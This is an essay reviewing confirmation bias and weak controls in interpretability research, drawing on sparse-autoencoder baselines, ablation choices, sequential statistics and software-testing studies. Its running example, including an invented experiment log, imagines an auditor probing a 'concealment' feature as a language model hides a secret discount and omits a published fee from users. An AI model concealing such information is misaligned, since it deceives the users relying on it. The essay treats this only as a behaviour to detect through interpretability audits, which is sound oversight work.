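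In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in a model, with versions whose training was restricted. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values, or kept each direction close to a random start, and trained the rest as usual. On how well labels predicted firing, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and ordinary autoencoders 0.90. On targeted edits to the model's answers, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found a direction the model uses.

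One of these baselines is only partly random. Each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction unrelated to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the baseline may have learned a good deal. But Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. On that data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variation.

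A random direction can show that an intervention was too strong, but the auditor needs off-target prompts, such as the translation task from the previous section, to show that it was too broad. RAVEL, a benchmark for editing the facts a model represents about things such as cities, includes this control by rewarding edits that leave other attributes unchanged. Copying the whole activation is a good reference for the size of an effect but not for its precision. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, it does badly on RAVEL because it changes every attribute at once.

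Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report an ablation that largely passed an off-target test. They trained models to choose steps in short logical proofs, some needing one rule and some needing several. They then ablated components that appeared in the circuit for combined rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and held up fairly well on the single-rule ones. (A circuit is a set of components that researchers take to produce a behaviour together.)

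### Explanations of untrained models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

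Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the model with fresh random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues compared the trained model with 20 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 4.8%, and the trained model had to outperform all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The middle layers did pass for parts of speech, so the test can detect real structure.

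Readable labels need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, and most clearly in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. The labels performed at about chance level when the experimenters gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared.

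In random models, the features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained models the later layers had features that responded to more varied text. The auditor's label could therefore predict quite well when her feature fires, even if the feature only responds to the word "confidential". To test this, she can write some prompts that contain a secret but not the word, and others that contain the word but no secret.

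Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Beating one shows that training contributed something to the result, but not that the trained model uses a particular direction for a particular purpose. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a random-network baseline applies to a whole network, so it can't establish what happens at a single location within it.

### Compensation and the choice of ablation

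The controls so far catch false successes, but an ablation can also fail when the hypothesis is right. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the "hydra effect", in which removing an important component barely changes a model's behaviour because other components compensate. GPT-2 Small has backup heads like this for the task with Mary and John. So if the model keeps concealing things after the auditor ablates her feature, a backup may have taken over.

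A researcher who suspects that a backup component compensates for an ablated feature can ablate the two separately and then together. If each ablation alone has little effect and the joint one has a large effect, compensation is a good explanation. She can also hold later components at their values from the normal run, so that they can't respond to the loss. But she can't invoke an unnamed backup whenever an ablation lacks the predicted effect, since that would protect her hypothesis from any result.

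Redundant pathways can also make a wrong explanation look complete. Méloux and colleagues note that if pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, a circuit containing either one alone passes the usual test. A researcher who finds A first may report it as the mechanism.

The result can also depend on how the researcher ablates a component. Setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt removes different information, and Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that this choice changes circuits' scores. Sheng and Fu observe that in the indirect object identification task, different heads can appear necessary depending on whether the replacement prompt swaps the names or changes the sentence. In their own experiments, two models seemed to share most of their important heads when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties in the heads' scores, but far fewer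 when they broke ties at random.

The result of an intervention can depend on how many units it changes. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a digit-recognition network with a simplified version that kept 256 of 512 units in one layer. The two agreed on 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A researcher could honestly report either figure. As a control, she can test a second ablation method or strength, chosen before she sees the first result. If the two results disagree, she should limit her claim to the conditions under which it held.

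### Testing a whole circuit

Grant and colleagues name three criteria from earlier work on circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, which tests sufficiency. It is complete if nothing outside it can produce the behaviour, so that ablating the circuit removes the behaviour, which tests necessity. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

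A circuit can score high on sufficiency without being minimal. Asiaee tested five circuits for the task with Mary and John by copying the activations of 3 to 13 heads from normal runs into runs on altered prompts. The circuits restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour, and the one with 3 heads did nearly as well as the one with 13. To learn whether the other ten heads contribute anything, a researcher has to remove each head in turn and measure the loss. She should also remove some pairs, because two heads that can replace each other will both look unnecessary when removed one at a time.

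Claudia Shi and colleagues turned such criteria into formal hypothesis tests in 2024. The basic idea is to test whether a circuit does better than chance. To test sufficiency, a researcher could draw 99 random circuits of the same size as hers and apply the formula from the BERT experiment. If none scores as well as her circuit, the p-value is 1/100.

To test whether a circuit is minimal, a researcher could compare the loss from removing each part with the losses from removing parts she had added at random. A circuit with 13 parts needs 13 tests, so a simple correction for multiple testing requires each p-value to be at most 5%/13, or about 0.4%. With B random comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so she needs at least 259. A handful of random controls can reveal a bad result but is too few to support a claim about every part of a circuit.

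### Stopping when the result looks good

These calculations assume that the researcher decided in advance how many tests to run. In practice, she watches the results arrive and may stop once they look convincing. Suppose she compares steered answers with unsteered ones, and a judge picks the more evasive answer in each pair. If steering has no effect, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. She counts the result as support if a result at least as strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

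If a researcher commits to 20 pairs, she needs 15 wins, and the chance of false support is 2.1%. If she checks after every pair and stops as soon as the count is good enough for that number of pairs (5 out of 5, 7 out of 8, 9 out of 11 and so on), the chance rises to 9.9%. With no limit on the number of pairs, she is certain to reach a good enough count eventually. Each check is another opportunity for a lucky run to count as support, and stopping at a high point prevents later results from pulling the average back down.

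Asiaee's method, published in July 2026, allows her to keep looking. It replaces the usual 95% interval, which is valid for one number of tests fixed in advance, with a confidence sequence. This is an interval that she recalculates after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among the looks. The nth look receives δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 5% over an endless series. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval then extends on each side of the average by

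√[ln(2/δₙ) / 2n]

After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a researcher who had committed to 2,000 tests and looked once. A second version gives a much smaller margin when scores vary little. For each possible value of the true score, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rules out a value if the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars. On the circuits in GPT-2 Small, this reduced the margin to about 0.005. This version needed 102 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

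The method also lets a researcher run more tests where she has found failures. She draws some tests from her original population and some from the suspicious area, then gives less weight to the kinds of test she has oversampled, so that the average still describes the original population. However, this can take more tests than random sampling. In one comparison, Asiaee needed a median of 3,800 tests to confirm a borderline claim when he steered the sampling towards past failures, and 1,217 when he sampled at random. Random sampling needed fewer tests even to show that a poor claim was false, with a median of 88 against 118.

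The guarantee covers one claim about one population of tests. If the auditor changes her label from "concealment" to "confidential material", she is making a new claim and should test it on new prompts. If she expects to try ten labels, she can keep the total risk of error to 5% by allowing each label 0.5%. A narrow interval around the effect of a patch does not rule out a dormant pathway, because the interval describes the size of the effect, not its cause.

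### Faulty methods and biased testers

Most of these errors have nothing to do with psychology. An impartial researcher who trained a direction in GPT-2's neuron block would have found the same 46.7% effect, so controls are worth running whoever the tester is. But testers can also cause errors themselves. Wason's students received an accurate "yes" or "no" every time, and most still went wrong because of the triples they chose.

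Confirmation bias and ambiguous tests reinforce each other. If a researcher tries four ablation methods, each with an independent 5% chance of a false success, and reports only the best result, her chance of false support is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. She can also count a successful ablation as support and blame a failed one on a backup component that compensated for the ablated one. Bias also keeps the test ambiguous, because a researcher who likes her result has little reason to run a control that might undermine it.

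Distributed alignment search has a similar bias because its optimiser selects directions that produce the predicted output. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the resulting excess by changing the training target. A researcher's own preference for one result needs a different remedy. Before starting, she can write down the ablation method, the prompts, the stopping rule and the result that would count as failure, or let a colleague who doubts the hypothesis choose them.

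## How to judge whether testing was one-sided

The mistakes Wason's students made would matter less here if interpretability researchers tested their ideas differently, but no study seems to have checked. That would require recording the interventions researchers run on models and sorting them by what the researchers expected to happen. Wason could sort his students' tests because each student wrote down a reason before hearing the answer. An interpretability paper presents the experiments behind its final claim, but readers usually can't tell what the researchers believed when they ran each one.

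The closest studies asked people about their work. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 industry practitioners, who often used interpretability to compare their understanding of a model with their colleagues' and to build trust within the organisation. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, with one question about how they had checked that their explanations were correct. These answers are little help in judging whether testing was one-sided, because someone who ran twenty positive tests and no negative ones can truthfully say that she tested her explanation. It would be more revealing to ask how she could find out if she were wrong, as Wason asked his students.

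Some researchers in the field think it has a problem. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls conflating hypotheses with conclusions "regrettably" commonplace. This is an informed opinion rather than a count, and the existing counts come from published papers.

### Audits of published papers

Lin and Liu (2026) provide the most direct audit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, concluding from a successful patch that a model uses a component requires assuming that the patch did not work through a dormant pathway.

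Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four lines of interpretability research, and a single coder assessed each one. By their coding, no paper contained a falsifiability test, and three contained a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers used a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to do so. Three more did this with some caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the scores separate from the assumptions.

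Lin and Liu's finding that none of the ten papers had a falsifiability test seems to mean only that none directly tested the assumptions behind its causal claim. Even Makelov and colleagues, who showed that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, received a "partial". Other papers in the sample report ablations and patches, which are positive tests that could have refuted their hypotheses. Lin and Liu also picked the papers by hand, and say that the results don't estimate how common the pattern is.

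They then had two people code 30 papers from titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Nineteen papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions if the coders' disagreements are resolved by the stricter standard, and 26 did if they are resolved by the looser one. The coders often disagreed. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu treat as robust the finding that none of the 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions, but the coders could not have seen such a section because they read only the abstracts.

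Among the 30 papers, all six on sparse autoencoders replaced assumptions with a score under the stricter standard, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to published work on patching illusions. If they are right, researchers become more careful once a particular failure is well known, much as people in Coenen and colleagues' experiments chose better interventions after positive testing had worked poorly for them. The samples are tiny, though, and some of the seven patching papers may themselves be critiques of patching.

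Lin and Liu want journals and conferences to require five things of a paper that uses causal language:

1. The abstract says whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
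5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Under the fourth rule, an auditor who steers with a concealment feature would have to state that her conclusion assumes the vector isn't working through a dormant pathway, and name a result that would suggest it is. She could do this without looking for that result. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, but a sceptical reader would still know which experiment to run.

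### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A one-sided set of tests does less harm if the researcher claims no more than the tests support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often papers claim more. They rated the method and the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers, each on the same three-step scale. The lowest step is correlation, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case, along with claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. A claim goes beyond its evidence if its wording is rated higher than its method. For instance, a researcher may find that patching some components changes the output and then claim to have found "the circuit", although other circuits might do the same job.

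Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims and rated them under human supervision. It rated 53.5% of the claims it could score as stronger than their evidence supported. Seven models then rated all the claims again, including Claude Opus 4.5 working from a fixed prompt. Their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 41.9%. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and left 84% of them unchanged.

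Much of the disagreement is about what ordinary verbs mean. The instructions to the models put "encodes" on the highest step, so a researcher who trains a probe and writes that a layer "encodes" sentiment has overclaimed by two steps. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which would not be an overclaim here. The instructions also treated "may encode" as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused the claims that rested only on conventional phrasing, the rate of overclaiming fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

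The study is more useful for the kind of overclaim it found. About three-quarters of the overclaims went a single step beyond the evidence, typically by describing an intervention as though it had revealed the one true mechanism. Ruling out other mechanisms takes a discriminating test, so a researcher who has run only positive tests has no basis for writing "the circuit" rather than "a circuit", however many of those tests succeeded.

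### Two explanations of one small network

One well-documented dispute shows that even careful researchers can test one-sidedly. Five objects in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single one of those 120. Several groups have trained small networks to name that single rearrangement when given any two. Few interpretability problems are easier, because researchers can check all 14,400 possible inputs and mathematicians understand the task completely.

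In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads the answer off the product. They had four lines of evidence. The outputs followed the pattern the algorithm predicts, the matrices appeared in the network's weights, and the product appeared in its hidden layer. Ablating the parts the algorithm needs destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm. Ablating the rest was a negative test, because their hypothesis predicted no effect.

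Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task but found that its neurons respond to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as the set of every rearrangement that sends 1 to 5. A neuron fires when the answer is certainly outside its set, and together the neurons eliminate every answer but one. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond a trivial case, and argued that cosets would produce most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence even without it.

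They then tested the coset explanation with several interventions, and each result matched their prediction. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this task has none of the cosets the explanation needs, so these networks must work in some other way. The table shows the average accuracy after each intervention.

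| Intervention | Coset prediction | Rearrangement networks | 53-hour networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights that read the first and second inputs | Accuracy collapses | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input's signal | Accuracy collapses | 0% | 0% |
| Flip both signs | No harm | 100% | 99.69% |
| Stop the neurons discarding negative values, and make those values positive | No harm, or some benefit | 100% | 99.88% |
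| Add noise averaging +1 | More harm than noise averaging −1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | Less harm than noise averaging +1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every prediction of the coset explanation also came true in networks that can't use cosets. So the interventions' success did little to support the explanation, although their failure could have counted against it. Stander and colleagues had emphasized that making negative values positive helped the network, which the matrix explanation didn't predict. Wu and colleagues traced this benefit to simple arithmetic. The change roughly doubles the signals the network relies on, which helps if the network is already almost always right.

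Both sides had run positive and negative tests, so counting each kind would not have revealed the problem, which was that neither set of tests separated the two explanations. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests that researchers instead ask how likely a method would be to reveal that the proposed mechanism is absent. The 53-hour networks show that these interventions were not very likely to do so.

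Wu and colleagues found that each research team had seen part of a larger structure. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, which produces both the matrix patterns and the cosets. This also explains why networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues' readers. The common type needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

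To check their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network from an explanation, limits how far the real network can differ from it, and so proves a minimum accuracy for the real one. An explanation that leaves out something important yields a poor guarantee. On 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for roughly half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did depart from their account, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks. (A poor guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one, because the program may simply have been too pessimistic.)

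The dispute shows that a hypothesis can pass a respectable set of published interventions even when they don't favour it over its main rival. It is only one case, and it drew attention because people disagreed about it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### People who are given explanations

Most people who rely on interpretability, such as readers of a safety audit, decide whether to believe an explanation they are given and never design a test. Early studies of such people dealt mainly with image models. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews two studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The maps did not help people predict a model's answers in one study, from 2017, and helped only slightly in the other, from 2020.

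*HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods by showing people one prediction at a time, with its explanation, and asking how confident they were that the prediction was right. People tended to believe the predictions whether or not they were correct, which *HIVE* calls confirmation bias. This is bias in interpreting evidence, since the participants didn't choose any tests. The study compared their results with chance rather than with the results of a group who saw no explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the trust.

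Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 non-experts use the logit lens, a tool that decodes a language model's intermediate layers as if they were its last. The participants found the results hard to evaluate. Several said they trusted the tool because of their conversations with the people running the session, rather than because of its output. A policymaker who trusts an audit because she trusts the auditor is in a similar position, and is unlikely to notice if the auditor ran only positive tests.

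These studies are weak evidence about researchers, who know the tools far better and do choose their tests. But they suggest that readers will often fail to notice one-sided testing.

### What papers leave out

Researchers may well test their ideas more fairly than their papers suggest. Suppose a researcher tries ten explanations, refutes nine and writes a paper about the tenth. Every experiment in the paper will be a success, though she may have tested her ideas rigorously. Papers also tend to leave out dull results, such as a feature that didn't activate on fifty unrelated prompts, and these often come from negative tests. Stander and colleagues mention that they too noticed the matrix patterns early on and arrived at cosets only after further investigation. Most papers include less than this about earlier ideas.

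Positive tests are often the best way to expose an error, as Klayman and Ha argued, so a paper full of them may contain the right tests. An audit that simply counted positive tests would penalise researchers for using them even when they were the best choice.

The defence that researchers ran tests without reporting them is less convincing for discriminating tests. A result that favours a researcher's explanation over a serious rival is the best evidence she could publish, so she has a strong reason to report it. If a paper contains no such result, probably nobody ran a discriminating test, or somebody did and the result was unwelcome.

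The evidence therefore suggests that papers often don't state what would count against a claim, and that some well-regarded ones report interventions that can't distinguish the claim from its rivals. It doesn't show that researchers mostly run tests they expect to succeed. Showing that would require looking at what they did before writing their papers.

### Coding an experiment log

A research team can settle the question for its own work by keeping a log. Each entry needs five things, and the researcher has to write the hypothesis and the prediction before she runs the test:

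- the hypothesis she holds at that moment
- the result she predicts
- the type of test (positive, negative or target)
- whether a named rival explanation predicts a different result
- what she did in response to the result.

The log is useless if the hypothesis is too vague to predict anything. Leavitt and Morcos show how to sharpen a vague hypothesis, starting with the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how networks function. Nobody could refute this, because it doesn't specify what we would observe if it were false. "We should find such neurons" could be false, but finding them would prove little. "Ablating them should lower accuracy" is better, since it specifies an experiment and the expected result.

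Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version of the hypothesis is more specific and includes a rival hypothesis. If single neurons matter, ablating the ones that respond to curves should reduce the network's accuracy on round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should reduce it more. If networks instead rely on directions spread across many neurons, ablating those directions should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons does. A researcher studying the concealment feature could likewise name confidential material as the rival explanation and write down what each explanation predicts when the model reveals a secret.

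Here is an invented log for that feature.

| Entry | Hypothesis | Test and prediction | Type | Does the rival predict otherwise? | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concealment | Twenty prompts with a secret to withhold: fires | Positive | Confidential material: no | Fires on all 20 | Kept |
| 2 | Concealment | Ablate while the model hides a secret discount: it hides less | Positive | Confidential material: no | Hides less | Kept |
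| 3 | Concealment | Request for a soup recipe: silent | Negative | Confidential material: no | Silent | Kept |
| 4 | Concealment | The model tells a user her own password: silent | Negative | Confidential material: yes | Fires | Reworded |
| 5 | Potential concealment | The model omits a fee that the company publishes: fires | Positive | Confidential material: yes | Silent | Repeated three times, then dropped |
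| 6 | Confidential material | A secret without the word "confidential": fires | Positive | The word "confidential": yes | Fires | Kept |

Four of the six entries are positive tests, but that share is a poor measure of the quality of her work. Entry 5, a positive test, ruled out her original idea, while entry 3, a negative test, was almost worthless because nearly any explanation of the feature predicts that it would be inactive on a request for soup. The share also depends on what counts as one test. If a coder counted the twenty prompts in entry 1 separately, 23 of 25 tests would be positive. Counting one test per prediction is fairer, since the twenty prompts all tested the same prediction.

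The column about rivals is more informative. Entries 1 to 3 all succeeded, but the rival explanation, confidential material, also predicted all three results. If the auditor had written her report then, she would have had three kinds of evidence and no reason to prefer her explanation to the rival. Each of the last three entries distinguished between two explanations, and two of them produced disconfirming results.

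Her responses show the other forms of confirmation bias. After entry 4, she changed "concealment" to "potential concealment", which excused the failure without predicting anything new. A coder should mark a rewording like this as a rescue unless the new version rules out a result that the old one allowed. She also accepted the first three results immediately but repeated entry 5 three times before believing it. It is sensible to repeat a test that gives a surprising result, but a researcher who repeats only the tests with unwelcome results gives a false hypothesis extra chances to survive.

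Someone else should fill in the column about rival explanations, without seeing the results. The auditor would have left it blank, because she hadn't thought of confidential material when she made her first entries. The coder must also work out what each rival predicts instead of guessing, or try the test on a model where the rival is known to be true. Even experts can misjudge what another explanation can account for, as Stander and colleagues did when they interpreted their own results.

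Two people should code the same entries independently and report how often they agree, since Lin and Liu's coders differed so much. They can also note, for each entry, whether a more informative test would have taken about the same effort. The password prompt in entry 4, for example, was no harder to write than the soup prompt in entry 3. If a log contains many entries like the soup prompt, and the researcher could have thought of the better test at the time, her testing was one-sided regardless of the balance of positive and negative tests.

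## What studies of software testers and debuggers show

Without such logs from interpretability researchers, the closest comparison is with software testing, where several studies have counted the tests people choose. A tester usually works from a specification, which describes what a program should do, and writes test cases, each pairing an input with its expected result. Developers also debug, which means looking for the cause of a failure they have already seen. Debugging resembles interpretability more closely than testing does, because nobody has written down the answer in advance.

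### Three meanings of "positive test"

Software researchers use "positive test" somewhat differently from Klayman and Ha. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, call a test positive if its input is valid. Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark, in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, call a test positive if it checks something the specification states. For Klayman and Ha, whether a test is positive depends on what the tester's hypothesis predicts.

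The three meanings can conflict. Suppose a tester is checking a form's telephone number field and hypothesizes that it accepts entries that contain only digits and rejects all others.

| What she enters | What the specification requires | By valid input | By specification | By hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven-digit number | Accept digits | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| A person's name | Reject letters | Negative | Positive | Negative |
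| A 500-digit number | Nothing stated | Negative | Negative | Positive |

In the studies below, a preference for positive tests means that testers kept to valid input or to the specification. This may or may not be a positive test strategy in Klayman and Ha's sense.

### What testers choose to test

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tended to test only what the software's specification described. Leventhal and colleagues also studied the effects of expertise, the completeness of the specification and errors in the program. Testers favoured positive tests in every condition, though somewhat less if they were more expert or had a fuller specification. In some cases the preference was stronger when the program contained errors. In a second study, testers talked aloud, and their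 hypotheses came largely from the specification.

Teasley's group found that testers are four times as likely to choose a positive test as a negative one, according to Calikli and Bener's *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (2015). Practitioners report a similar imbalance in their own work. For *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners what share of their tests were negative. Thirty-five said 25% or less, 17 gave a higher figure, and eight didn't know.

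Running four tests of promised functions for every other test isn't necessarily a mistake, since tests of promised functions can also fail. Showing that testers chose badly requires evidence that the tests they neglected would have found more errors.

Čaušević and colleagues asked 14 master's students to write a program that scores a bowling game, along with tests for it. All the programs had the same interface, so the experimenters could run each student's tests on every other student's program. The students wrote 146 positive tests, which detected 226 errors, and 71 negative tests, which detected 348. Negative tests therefore detected about three times as many errors per test (4.9 versus 1.5), but the students wrote only about half as many of them.

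The students had written their programs to handle the specified cases, so they had probably already removed most of the errors there. That would explain why this result seems to conflict with Klayman and Ha's conclusion that positive tests are often the better way to expose a mistake.

The count may also make the negative tests look more effective than they were. If one test failed on ten programs, Čaušević and colleagues counted ten errors. And where the specification doesn't define the correct behavior, a student who expects an error message may "detect an error" in a program that returns zero, although neither that student nor the one who wrote the program is wrong.

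### Testing under time pressure

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, report three replications of an experiment first run at the University of Oulu in Finland. In the original, 42 master's students designed tests for an application that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. Half had 30 minutes and frequent reminders of the time, and the other half had an hour. None of the students ran their tests.

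The experimenters called a test consistent if it checked something in the specification and inconsistent if it went beyond it. They scored each student's bias as

z = c/C − ic/IC

where c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student wrote, and C and IC are the numbers of each that were possible. The experimenters' final list had 18 consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. A student who wrote six consistent tests and three inconsistent ones would score 6/18 − 3/50, or about 0.27. All 42 students scored above zero, even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think of inconsistent tests.

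The score sets a strange standard, however. The students wrote about nine tests each, and to score close to zero with nine, a student would have to write two consistent tests and seven inconsistent ones, which would leave most of the specification unchecked. What a specification leaves out also has no natural limit. The experimenters first listed 37 inconsistent tests, then added 13 that the students had thought of, and each addition made the students look more biased. The plain counts are better evidence, and they also show that the students wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones.

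Time pressure had no detectable effect in Oulu, and the students with more time had slightly higher bias scores. But with 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Salman and colleagues analysed all four experiments together, time pressure significantly increased the bias, though results differed between sites for reasons they couldn't identify. The joint result deserves more weight than the Oulu result, and it agrees with Coenen and colleagues' finding that people choosing interventions relied more on positive tests when hurried.

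Working testers also cite time pressure as a reason for testing only within the specification. In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 testers and identified twenty influences on whether they stayed within the specification or tested beyond it. Time pressure added to the effect of other influences that kept them within it, while experience led them to test beyond it. The interviews suggest that having other project members review the tests, or dividing the tests among several people, may help. But these are the testers' own accounts from a single setting, so they don't show how large any of the effects are.

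### Bias scores and defective code

Some researchers have measured bias with puzzles instead of by counting tests. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, gave Wason's number task and versions of his "if P, then Q" puzzle to 36 employees of a telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. At the company, they identified 124 groups of developers who had worked on the same files and compared each group's scores with the share of its files that were defective. The scores accounted for about 42% of the variation in defects.

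That figure is less impressive than it looks. Fewer than 20 developers made up all 124 groups, so the same people's scores appear repeatedly. The scores also included how well and how quickly developers answered logic questions, so they may partly measure general ability. Calikli and Bener did not examine which tests these developers ran on their code, so the result can't show that one-sided testing caused the defects.

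Calikli and Bener's results for testers are harder to interpret. Testers who reported more bugs than average were less strategic in the number task, and they also let more defects reach customers. Calikli and Bener suggest these testers may have had the most defective code to test. If so, the number of bugs a tester reports is a poor measure of skill.

The findings on experience also seem to conflict. Experience reduced the bias in Leventhal and colleagues' experiments but had little effect on Calikli and Bener's scores. Among the graduate students, those with more industry experience did significantly better on only one measure, the logic puzzles about software, where they scored 83% against 72%. The findings may differ because testers learn which tests tend to break a program without getting better at testing hypotheses in general. If so, an auditor's record in software testing, or her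 success at Wason's task, would be weak evidence of how well she tests a feature.

Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, extended the sample to 88 people and concluded that reasoning skill, not experience or company size, distinguished those with low bias. The conclusion is almost circular because the bias scores came from reasoning puzzles.

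### Wrong guesses in debugging

*Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a study in which researchers watched ten developers at an American start-up do their ordinary work for up to an hour each. The researchers divided this work into 2,084 actions and judged that 953 of them (46%) involved at least one of 28 biases. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of the biased actions but only 31% of the others.

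These figures cover many biases besides confirmation bias, including overconfidence and a preference for default settings. The people labeling the biases also worked from transcripts of whole sessions, so they may have been quicker to see bias in a step they knew had failed.

When one developer's query returned nothing, he decided that its syntax was wrong. He kept changing the syntax and didn't notice that his editor had stopped colouring the code, a sign that his programming environment had failed. He could explain each failed attempt by assuming that he hadn't yet found the right syntax, so he could have gone on indefinitely without doubting his explanation.

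*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) describes a similar case from a live-streamed programming session. After getting an error message, a developer spent about 20 minutes trying explanations he found on the internet, such as typing mistakes or the wrong compiler. Then two viewers suggested that he had linked a software library incorrectly. He searched for that and fixed the problem.

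To find out how common such wrong guesses are, Alaboudi and LaToza gave 20 graduate students, many of them working developers, three short web programs with one defect each. Participants watched the program run, then read its code, and finally could edit and run it. At each stage they wrote down every explanation they could think of, so the experimenters saw ideas that people would normally test and discard without mentioning them.

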